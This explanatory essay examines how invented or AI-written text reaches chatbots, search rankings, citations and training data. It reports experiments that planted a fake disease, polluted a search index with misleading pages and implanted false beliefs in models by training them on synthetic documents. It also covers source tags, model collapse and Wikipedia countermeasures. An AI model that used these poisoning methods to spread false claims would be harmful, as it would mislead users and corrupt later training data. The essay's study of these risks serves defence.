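The path from the fake preprint to the peer-reviewed article is well documented, because the preprint server and the journal recorded the dates and anyone can read the reference. The chatbots' role is harder to judge, because the experiment had no control group.

A chatbot may describe a made-up thing even if nobody has written about it. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers invented 200 species names and asked 57 models about them. The models could reply that they didn't know the species, but 33.6% of their answers treated it as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. A confident but vague answer to "What is bixonimania?" may therefore not be caused by the planted pages.

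Some answers are better evidence that the planted text reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they eventually suggested bixonimania. A model is very unlikely to produce that word by chance, just as two physicists are very unlikely to make up the same wrong page number. So the chatbots almost certainly got the word from the planted text, provided she hadn't used it earlier in those conversations.

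It is less clear which text reached the chatbots and how. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to training on web archives such as Common Crawl. But the name was only weeks old in April 2024, and developers usually need months to train and release a large model, so the chatbots more likely found the text for their first answers through a web search. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so answers from earlier that month must have relied on the blog posts or on details in the question.

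She also believes that the Cureus article made the models more confident that the disease was real. This is plausible and would complete a loop, but showing it would require comparing the models' answers from before and after the article. The models and their search tools also changed over those months. No one outside the study knows how Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint. A chatbot could have suggested it, or they could have searched for papers on blue light.

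A controlled version would need several invented diseases. Researchers could randomly assign each disease one kind of support: no pages, blog posts only, a preprint, or a preprint that a journal article cites. They could ask each chatbot the same questions with and without web search. This would raise an ethical problem, since each fake disease might mislead someone who is ill. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm from a single invented disease.

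### Adding AI pages to a search index

Researchers can avoid that problem by working with a private collection of pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) did this at the South Korean search company NAVER in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions with reference answers, and saved ten web pages for each from Google's results. They then added up to twenty AI-written pages per question, one at a time, raising the contamination rate from 0% to 67%.

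The researchers generated the AI-written pages with GPT-5-nano, the kind of small, cheap model a content farm might use. For the first test, they gave it a random selection of the ten original pages and told it to combine them into one article. It was to write as a search engine optimisation specialist and include distinctive words from the originals.

Two programs ranked the pages. BM25, an older method that many search systems still use, scores a page by how often it contains the words of the question. Rare words count for more, and long pages get no advantage for their length. The other ranker was GPT-5-nano. The same model then wrote an answer from the top ten pages and cited the ones it used. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared these answers with the reference answers.

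| Ranker | AI share of pool | AI share of top ten | AI share of cited pages | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

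At every step, AI pages made up a larger share of the top ten than of the pool. The two shares would have matched if the rankings had not depended on who wrote a page or what it contained. When the pool held ten pages of each kind, BM25 put an average of 6.8 AI pages and 3.2 originals in the top ten, so an AI page was about twice as likely as an original to appear there. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, it was about three times as likely. AI pages made up a still larger share of the pages the model then cited.

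Yu and colleagues describe the result as reliance "almost exclusively" on AI-generated evidence, which is a little too strong, since about a fifth of the top ten pages were still original. But someone who tracked only the accuracy of the answers would not have noticed this reliance, a state Yu and colleagues call "deceptively healthy".

### Why accuracy stayed level

In the test, GPT-5-mini rated 67% of the AI pages correct, compared with 52% of the pages they displaced. A page that combines several others has more chances to include the right answer, and some of the displaced pages may not have addressed the question.

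If ranking within each group didn't depend on correctness, the share of correct pages in BM25's top ten would rise from 52% to about 64% as the AI pages came in, which should have been enough to notice. But the answers under BM25 didn't become more accurate. This makes sense if the AI pages added little new information. The model first read ten human pages, and later read two of those plus eight AI pages that each drew on the same original ten. By the earlier calculation for correlated sources, those eight AI pages would count for far fewer than eight sources.

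The experiment shows how easily AI pages can take over search results, but it is a mild test of how that affects their accuracy, because none of the AI pages was more than one step from the originals. On the web, the next digest may summarise earlier digests, and each step can drop a qualification or add a mistake. The original pages may also have disappeared by then, if their publishers can't make money from a site that few people visit.

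Some features of the set-up could have enlarged the AI pages' advantage. One model wrote the pages, ranked them and chose which to cite, and it may favour its own writing. It also had access to the distinctive words in the competing pages. A real content farm could get those words from the current search results, but ordinary authors who use a chatbot usually wouldn't. The starting rate of 0% is also an assumption, because the "original" pages came from Google's results and some may already have contained AI text.

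### Misleading pages

In the second test, the AI pages were meant to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote an attention-grabbing article on each question without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. GPT-5-mini still judged 38% of these pages correct.

Misleading pages made up 14% of BM25's top ten results when they were a third of the pool, 24% when they were half, and 19% when they were two-thirds. Each figure is well below their share of the pool, so BM25 ranked the misleading pages lower than the originals on average. The fall from 24% to 19% looks odd, since adding more misleading pages shouldn't help the originals. It probably happened because BM25 scores depend on how rare each word is in the whole pool, and the new pages changed that.

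With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, misleading pages almost never appeared in the top ten results. At the highest contamination rate, about one appeared for every hundred lists. The model that wrote the answers also rarely cited misleading pages, which received at most 0.5% of its citations when BM25 was the ranker.

Yu and colleagues describe the language model as a filter, concluding that it recognised the false claims. It may have, because many of the questions have answers that a model would have learned in training. But the pages with false claims may also have answered the questions less directly than the helpful pages did, because GPT-5-nano wrote them without the originals or their distinctive words. A fairer test would start with the helpful pages and change only the answer.

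Under BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% as Yu and colleagues added misleading pages, and they treat this as evidence that the pollution harmed the answers. But with the other ranker, the model saw practically no misleading pages and accuracy still moved from 68.4% to 66.6%, then up to 69.0% and down to 67.9%. The 2.6-point fall is only slightly larger than these chance movements. It could be real, since accuracy under BM25 fell at every reported step, but the experiment would need more questions to establish it.

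### Do search programs prefer AI text?

BM25 only counts words, so it must have ranked the helpful AI pages higher because of their vocabulary. Many newer search systems use a neural retriever, a trained model that converts questions and pages into lists of numbers and finds pages whose numbers are close to the question's. Training can bias such a model in ways nobody intended.

*Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering one such preference in 2024. They compared human-written passages with AI-written passages of similar meaning and found that mainstream neural retrievers tended to rank the AI versions higher. They called this source bias. In *Spiral of Silence*, also from 2024, Chen and colleagues simulated many rounds of search. Language models answered questions using retrieved passages, and their answers joined the collection for the next search. AI text kept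 ranking above human text and gradually pushed it out of the results.

These experiments come closer to testing style than Yu and colleagues' did, because the compared passages carry roughly the same information. The disagreement since then has been about what causes the bias. *Perplexity Trap* attributes it to predictability. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and models tend to write text that other models predict well. The researchers had a model rewrite passages with different amounts of randomness, which changes their perplexity, and concluded that retrievers overrate the predictable ones.

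Two papers from 2026 suggest instead that retrievers' preference for AI text comes from their training data. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* examined retrievers at different stages of training. Training on MS MARCO consistently produced a preference for AI text, and further training on AI-generated text strengthened it. Training on NQ320K, another collection of questions and human-written pages, produced a clear preference for human text. Training on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, had no consistent effect. Perplexity did not predict which passages the retrievers preferred, even when the researchers measured it with the retriever's own model.

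This contradicts the simple version of the perplexity explanation, since the same AI passages are equally predictable however the retriever was trained. It doesn't explain why the training collections have different effects. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that a retriever learns to use any surface feature that separates the relevant passages in its training examples from the irrelevant ones. If the relevant passages are mostly tidy paragraphs and the irrelevant ones are often fragments of menus or lists, the retriever can do well by favouring tidiness. It would then favour AI text, which is tidier still, even if the training collection contained none.

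If this is right, retrievers can make the same mistake as the training-data filters that scored pages higher for sounding like Wikipedia. In both cases, a program learned to recognise good text from examples and then favoured text that looked similar.

The 2024 finding therefore holds for many retrievers but isn't a general law. It may also be less well confirmed than it looks, because many retrievers are trained on the same collection, MS MARCO. If ten of these all prefer AI text, that is closer to one observation than to ten. These results also don't show whether a particular commercial search engine has the preference, which depends on what its developers trained it on and what other signals they use.

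### Which papers a model chooses to cite

After retrieval, a model still has to choose which of the pages in front of it to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* isolates this choice by removing the search step. The researchers collected 120 real papers on one subject, a method for training small models to imitate large ones. In each trial, they showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked it to write a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the author names, randomized the years, and left out citation counts and journals.

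If a model chose papers at random, the twelve most-cited would get 15.6% of the citations by luck, compared with 10% under an equal division. In the experiment they got between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times. This favouritism was detectable only with the limit of ten. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers.

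The eleven models mostly favoured the same papers. The average correlation between their preferences was 0.65, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Spreading the work over several models therefore helped little. The best mixture still had 55% of the average model's excess overlap between reference lists, compared with 60% for the least concentrated model alone.

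The models' shared preference could reflect good judgement if some of the papers are more useful than others. To check this, the researchers gave eight experts the same task. The experts' combined choices looked random, with 18.9% of citations going to the top twelve papers, compared with 18.7% expected by chance in this smaller test. But one person completed 41 of the 53 sets, and careless clicking would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that the models' favourites have no special merit. It does suggest specialists wouldn't necessarily choose the same papers.

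The preference depended on what the papers were about. After models reworded all the abstracts, GPT-5 mini still favoured the same papers. It tended to choose papers on general methods and theory over papers on applications such as speech recognition. The models may have learned which kinds of papers get cited, or they may share a judgement about what makes a paper worth citing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

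The researchers then ran the test for twelve rounds with eight of the models. Each model wrote 120 new texts per round, and the researchers added these to the papers it could be shown in the next round, until real papers made up only a twelfth of the collection. The models never changed. Being cited also didn't make a paper more likely to be shown again, so this isn't the familiar process in which popular papers become more popular because they are more visible.

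Citations nevertheless became more concentrated. In the last round, the most-cited tenth of papers received 31% to 40% of them. Most of this increase would have happened even with random choice, which would have given the top tenth 29%, because a fixed number of citations per round was spread over a growing collection. The models' preferences added to the concentration in every round but didn't grow stronger.

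At first, models cited a real paper 33% of the times it was shown, and by the end this rate had risen to 63%. But the average list of 30 then contained only 2.4 real papers, so a typical text cited 1.5 of them among its ten or so references. Real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%. Reporting only the citation rate or only the share would give a misleading picture of whether models protect human work from being crowded out.

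Competition is part of the explanation. Within a single round, a real paper was more likely to be cited when its list happened to include fewer other real papers. For the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper on the list lowered a paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. A model that tends to choose real papers can cite nearly all of them when there are two, but not when there are thirty.

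This preference for real papers seems to conflict with the retrievers' bias toward AI text and with the AI pages' success in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The explanation may be that the AI text was more useful in some cases than in others. Yu and colleagues' pages gathered the answers to a question in one place, which made them convenient to cite. The AI-written papers were reviews and opinion pieces, which are less useful to someone looking for a source on a method. Neither experiment separates the effect of a text's origin from the effect of its usefulness.

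### Names and repetition

These experiments provide some evidence about how models respond to the names attached to a text and to the number of texts that agree, but none of them required a model to choose between a trusted source and an obscure one that disagreed with it.

The invented names in the citation experiment carried no information, yet they slightly influenced which papers the models cited. For GPT-5 mini, the names and years together accounted for about 5% of the variation in how often it cited each paper, compared with about 90% for the content. Most of the effect came from the surnames, but no simple feature of a name, such as its length or first letter, explained which ones helped. The effect was about half as large for GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment did not measure how much a famous author or a respected university would add, because the models saw neither.

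The effect of repetition is harder to assess from the misleading pages because the researchers generated each one separately. One page may have moved an event to 1962 and another to 1975. A model that relies on agreement between sources would reject such pages, since they contradict each other as well as the originals. A content farm promoting the 1962 date would put it on every page, so the low rate of citations to misleading pages does not show that a model would resist a coordinated campaign.

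Some systems, such as MIRAGE, are designed to let the more repeated claim prevail, and siding with the majority is sometimes correct. Under the log-odds weights used for the eight websites, four independent sources that are each right 60% of the time outweigh one that is right 80% of the time, although three don't. If the four copied from one another, the more reliable source should easily outweigh them. An experiment that only counts how many repetitions it takes to change a model's answer therefore can't distinguish good reasoning from a mistake. To do so, it would have to show the model four independent reports in one condition and four copies of one report in the other, with enough information to tell them apart.

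## Experiments on training with source signals and AI text

An AI search engine stops citing a false page once the page is gone from its index, but deleting the page doesn't remove a claim that a model learned from it in training. The claim stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It therefore matters whether models learn more from some sources than from others, and whether they can work out which sources are reliable without being told.

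### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with two invented sources. Each source was a tag, a random string of six characters that meant nothing to the model beforehand. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The model read questions and answers about famous people, with an alias in place of each name. One pair might ask what "xyz" did and answer "queen". Separate documents said whom each alias stood for, and each of these definitions began with a tag. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers (xyz is Cleopatra). Definitions with the unreliable tag never did.
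2. The model read new definitions of other aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers agreed with the definitions more often if those definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the term implicit meta-learning for this effect, in which ordinary training changes how much the model later learns from each source. The effect was small but statistically clear. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

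The way training updates the model may be part of the explanation. Each step moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the current text. The researchers compared the direction for a definition with the direction for questions about the same alias. The two were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag, even if the model had not yet trained on that definition, so learning it would also improve the answers. The researchers don't claim to know why the directions become more similar.

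When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better if the alias's definition had a new tag than if it had the reliable tag. This doesn't fit a simple account of growing trust in the reliable tag. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. But when the researchers trained on everything in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

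They also tested tags that were only partly reliable. If a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it. When tags were 95% reliable, the model absorbed false definitions under the good tag more readily than true definitions under the bad tag. Relying on the tags this way is reasonable on average, but someone who gained control of a trusted tag could exploit it. The experiment selected at random which people got false definitions, whereas a content farm would choose which claims to falsify.

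In this experiment, a source is "reliable" if it agrees with the rest of the training text, which was the model's only basis for judging. If most of the question-and-answer pairs had come from copies of the unreliable source, the same process should have led the model to treat that source as reliable, as happened with the program that graded eight websites by agreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry, that a model could come to treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable if enough text seems to support them.

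### Domain names in pretraining

The address of a real web page already serves as a tag. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how such a tag affects how much knowledge a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must store to recall the facts as accurately as it did. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

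The researchers then added seven junk tokens for every useful one. For facts that appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. When every useful document began with the same marker, as if it came from wikipedia.org, capacity fell only by a factor of two, even though nobody had told the models what the marker meant.

The biographies were all equally fictional, so this result doesn't show that the models learned to value good sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a document's usefulness here depended on how often its subject came up, not on whether it agreed with other documents. The marker helped the models tell what was worth memorising. A network of sites that repeats the same claims on hundreds of pages would also be useful in this sense.

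In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used real web text instead of invented biographies. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, because a model that always saw domain names did badly without them. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. A standard model averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. They trained each model only once, so the one-point difference could be partly luck, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

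Putting a web address in front of a question also steered the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also raised scores on questions of this kind, so the model must have been responding to the words in the name. Anyone can register a name with those words in it. But the test measured how the model answers after seeing an address, and a site's name may have less effect on which of the site's claims the model absorbs in training.

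Gao and colleagues ran tests with scrambled web addresses and with topic labels, and concluded that the model uses the address mainly to group documents that belong together. If so, when a content farm buys a lapsed domain, the model would group the farm's new articles with the previous owner's honest ones.

Two other papers found limits to the method. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. The paper attributes this to a model trained with labels getting less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels sped up training but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. A label that marked text only as "reliable" or "unreliable" would be very coarse.

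These experiments show that a model can use a source signal when the signal was accurate or, at worst, randomly wrong in the training data. None of them included a tag that someone was trying to exploit.

### Labels that made little difference

Other experiments found that the source of a claim had little effect on whether models learned it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on documents supporting false claims and measured how far it then answered and reasoned as if the claims were true. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect of the training on some tests. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim plainly.

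The conditions in this experiment differed from those in the experiment with the tags, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The tags had predicted right and wrong answers throughout the first stage, so training encouraged the model to use them. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, all the documents in a run supported the same claim with the same kind of authority, so the training data never included an obscure institution contradicting a respected one.

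Slocum and colleagues also found that training implanted a false claim less firmly if it contradicted basic knowledge than if it was plausible, like the falsehoods in the Wikipedia loops. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could still spot the mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Even a warning attached to a false claim may not stop a model from learning it as true. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that described a claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres, and said it was false. The models came to treat the claims as true. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents repeated the warning many times or appeared to come from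 a debunked conspiracy website. Documents that named the real winner reduced the effect, but the models still affirmed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

The result makes sense given the source-weighted objective, the training loss in which each source has its own weight. A warning adds text but doesn't lower the weight of the sentence next to it, so the model still learns to predict that sentence. To reduce a conspiracy site's influence, a developer would have to lower its weight or remove it, and labelling it may achieve much less. However, these experiments trained finished models on a concentrated set of documents about one claim. In pretraining, other pages would usually contradict a claim about a well-known event.

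### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Copies of one mistake agree with each other, whereas independent mistakes tend to differ. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this affects what a model learns by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some runs and all followed one false rule in others.

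He then divided the probability the model gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error could have produced. A model that only reproduced its training text would score 50%.

| Errors in the training text | 86 million parameters | 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

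So the models slightly favored correct solutions when the errors were scattered, but not when the errors were consistent. The figure at 86 million parameters was slightly below 50%, largely because the false solutions were shorter.

The practical difference is larger than these shares suggest, because a model usually gives its most likely answer. Suppose half of the pages on a subject are right and the other half contain ten different mistakes. Each mistake gets about 5% of the probability, so the right answer is by far the most likely. If the wrong pages all make the same mistake, that mistake is as likely as the right answer. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with the consistent rule.

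When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models mostly followed it. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training text followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had to be far more common to mislead the models as much. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the text.

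Krestnikov once offered the explanation that a true system is simpler to store than a set of unrelated mistakes, but he withdrew it after two experiments designed to confirm it turned out to measure something else. In an exception to the main result, the models leaned towards the truth, at 55.6%, against one consistent rule that altered only the first step of a calculation. The models were small and the subject was mostly mathematics. When he trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", they again showed no preference for the true version.

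Citation loops produce consistent errors. Ten reporters copied a false local nickname for the Marrowick Bridge from one edit, so a model's training data contains "the Widow" ten times. If each reporter had misremembered the real nickname independently, the data would contain ten different names.

### Training on the output of earlier models

The best-known worry about AI text in training data is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues popularised the idea in a 2024 Nature paper. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits them with first formalising it and demonstrating it in OPT-125m, a small language model. They traced it to three sources of error: a finite sample misses rare things, a model can't represent every pattern in its data, and training doesn't find the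 best possible model. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the outcome as a loss of rare events and narrower output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the damage stays bounded if developers add AI text to the real data instead of replacing it. To see why, suppose the first generation estimates an average from a batch of real measurements, with an error variance of v. Each later generation gets a new batch of the same size, scattered around the previous estimate.

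If each generation uses only the newest batch, the errors add up, and after t generations the variance is tv. If each generation keeps all the earlier batches, the newest one makes up only 1/t of the pool. Its error is diluted by t, which divides the variance it adds by t². The total is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

and this never exceeds π²/6 times v, or about 1.64v.

| Data after ten generations | Error variance |
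|---|---|
| Only the newest AI batch | 10v |
| One real batch and nine AI batches | 1.55v |
| Ten real batches | 0.1v |

Researchers can agree on the results in the table and still disagree about whether they show collapse, because they define it differently. If collapse means that error grows without limit, keeping the real batch prevents it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the mixed pool has collapsed, since its variance is more than 15 times that of ten real batches. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. It argues that the popular belief that models will inevitably be ruined rests on a misreading of the evidence and has drawn attention away from more likely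 harms.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and considers a high enough share of real data critical for stability. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), most research has examined training on synthetic data alone, the case least like the web.

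### How one false claim survives

Even if the optimists are right about average quality, we can't infer much about a particular claim from that. In the example above, suppose the instrument used to measure the first real batch always read two units too high. Keeping that batch stops random errors from accumulating, but every later estimate is still two units too high.

Replacing the data can be worse, because rare claims disappear first. Suppose that one page in a collection gives the right date for a bridge and 20 give the same wrong date. Each generation of models repeats claims as often as it met them, and its output becomes the next collection, of the same size. The number of pages with the right date then varies by chance. If there is one such page, the next collection will have one on average, but there is a probability of 1/e, or 37%, that it will have none. The right date can never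 return after that. The chance that it has gone by generation g is

qg = e^(qg₋₁ − 1), starting from q₀ = 0

which comes to 73% after five generations. The wrong date disappears only if all 20 of its lines of descent die out, and the chance of that is 0.73²⁰, or about 0.2%. If developers keep the original pages, the right date survives, but so do the 20 pages that contradict it, and the wrong date remains the most likely answer.

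An overall test score would hardly reflect any of this. On a test with 10,000 questions, one wrong date changes the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a test is unlikely to include a question about the bridge. A model can therefore become better on average while it grows more confident in the error. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows a single false claim through several generations of training, although it would test citation loops more directly than any measure of collapse.

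### Do quality filters favour AI text?

A quality filter is a crude source weight, since it gives text that fails a weight of zero. If AI text passes more easily than human text, the filter raises the contamination rate. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawled pages contain AI text. If these pages were twice as likely to pass as the others, they would make up 39% of the pages left after filtering.

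Some filters were trained on examples that could lead them to favour AI text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text, 190,000 of them written by a language model. The examples of bad text were all ordinary web documents that a model had rated poorly. Such a classifier can do well in training by recognising how a language model writes. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the filter for DCLM, another widely used collection, was also trained with AI-written text as good examples and crawled pages as bad ones. Search programs may have acquired their preference for AI text in a similar way.

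The experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz comes closest to a direct test. All three filters gave higher average scores to a model's Wikipedia-style rewrites of web pages than to the originals, with averages rising from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers repeated the comparison with one of the filters in 26 subject areas, and the rewrites scored higher in every one. But AI wrote all the Wikipedia-style pages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of AI authorship. A fair test would include people's rewrites of the same pages.

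In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no general advantage for AI text. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and had language models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into longer documents and put these through a typical set of filters. Human comments survived about as often as the most varied AI comments, and more often than AI comments from a single model, partly because the filters remove text that resembles other text. Human and AI comments had similarly low scores for educational value.

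The two experiments suggest that a filter's preference depends more on which texts are compared than on whether a person or a model wrote them. A filter for textbook prose will favour a model's tidy rewrite over a messy web page, but neither version of a YouTube thread looks like a textbook. Neither experiment checked whether the text was true.

The filters are also part of a score loop, because models help to choose the training text for later models. Llama 2 scored sample pages for the filter that Meta used for Llama 3, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that Llama 3 then scored 460,000 pages to train the filter for FineWeb-Edu, a collection that developers have used to train further models. If Llama 2 overrated some style of writing, Llama 3 would have been trained on more of it and might have overrated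 it too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that a later Llama 3 model gave higher scores than people did, which is consistent with this account but doesn't show that the bias grew from one model to the next. The scores do contain useful information, since models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on educational tests than models trained on other open collections.

### The loop that nobody has run

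To fully test a source-weighted objective, researchers would need to train a model, use it to estimate each source's reliability, adjust the weights and retrain, for several rounds. They would also need anchor claims to distinguish rising accuracy from rising agreement. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or the simpler one of pretraining a model with weights that estimate how often each source is right. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* weights sources by reliability, but only in search and with weights set by hand. It gives text of unknown origin a weight of 0.35, slightly more than text labelled as AI-generated, so a publisher could raise the weight of its AI-generated text by removing the label.

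Research on retraining addresses a related problem. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, reviews methods that select or correct a model's output between rounds so that the model doesn't degrade when it is trained on that output. These methods work if the selection is reliable, and the paper notes that each assumes a developer who controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text or has correct labels. A developer who scores millions of websites has none of these advantages for most claims. With the eight websites, grading by agreement made the model more confident in the almanac but no more accurate. It is still unknown whether a real language model would do the same.

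## Remedies, and how to test a source-weighted objective

Editors and archive staff already use several remedies against circular sources. These affect the text that language models learn from, though nobody designed them for training models. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) warn in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* that any decline in Wikipedia's quality would spread, because AI systems use it both as training data and as a reference to check against.

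### Rules for editors

Wikipedia's ban on citing itself, its mirrors or publications that rely on it works only if the editor knows where a publication got its facts. Wikipedia's verifiability policy can also protect a citation loop that has already formed. As worded in April 2024, the policy puts the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores a sentence, and a footnote to a reliable source meets that burden. Anyone who then wants to remove the sentence must explain what is wrong with it or the source. Once an editor had restored the claim about Dave Gorman's hitchhike and cited a newspaper, the next person to delete it had to give a reason to doubt the newspaper.

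Dates can supply that argument. An editor uses the page history to find the edit that first added the claim, then looks for a source published before that edit. If there is one, the claim didn't start with the edit. If every source is newer, the editor can tag the footnote as a suspected loop. On the talk page of Wikipedia's list of incidents, an editor tried this on a suspected case involving the actor Roger Moore. Several pages repeated the claim, but none of the dated ones was older than the supposed edit, so the editor left the case on the list.

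Failing to find an older source doesn't prove a loop, since the original may be in a book that nobody has scanned. A program could compare the dates for every footnote on Wikipedia, but it would raise many false alarms, because editors often write a sentence first and add a newer source later. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) adds that many sources give no date for individual sentences, and that copying and paraphrasing make it hard to find where a statement first appeared. Publishers can also put false dates on their own pages, as the uploaders of the Zenodo papers did.

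In November 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a ban on using them to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided the model adds no content, and may use machine translation for articles from other Wikipedias.

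Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier that month. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told him that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". David Lovett, another veteran editor, thought the guideline wasn't strict enough.

Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* points out that the guideline applies only to the English edition and that detecting AI text is still unreliable. If editors can enforce the guideline, its main benefit may be fewer sentences unsupported by their footnotes, which were the most common problem in the articles Wiki Education examined. The guideline doesn't address the sources, so an editor who writes a sentence by hand and cites a content farm for it has still followed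 the rule on AI text.

### Lists and ratings of websites

Wikimédia France and the news outlet Next announced a partnership in November 2026 to keep content farms out of Wikipedia's footnotes, after finding the 30,000 references to sites on Next's list. According to LaLIST, the partnership aims to clean up the encyclopedia and block future false sources. Truong promised a targeted moderation tool when announcing the partnership. Next also has a free browser extension that warns readers when they open a listed site.

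Blocking a source when an editor tries to add it is better than deleting it later. The claim stays visibly unsourced, and nobody copies it in the belief that Wikipedia has checked it. But a list of domains has several weaknesses:

- It is always behind. Next receives dozens of new reports a week, while a publisher can register a new domain in minutes. Listing publishers as well as domains would help.
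- A long list can contain many mistakes even if the error rate is low. At 0.4%, which the editors' check of Next's first list couldn't rule out, a list of 20,000 would include 80 sites that don't belong on it.
- A domain may have had an honest owner before the farm bought it. The block should then apply only to pages published after the sale, and editors could link the older reports to archived copies.
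- It doesn't stop a claim that takes a detour. If a real newspaper copies the farm, editors can cite the newspaper.

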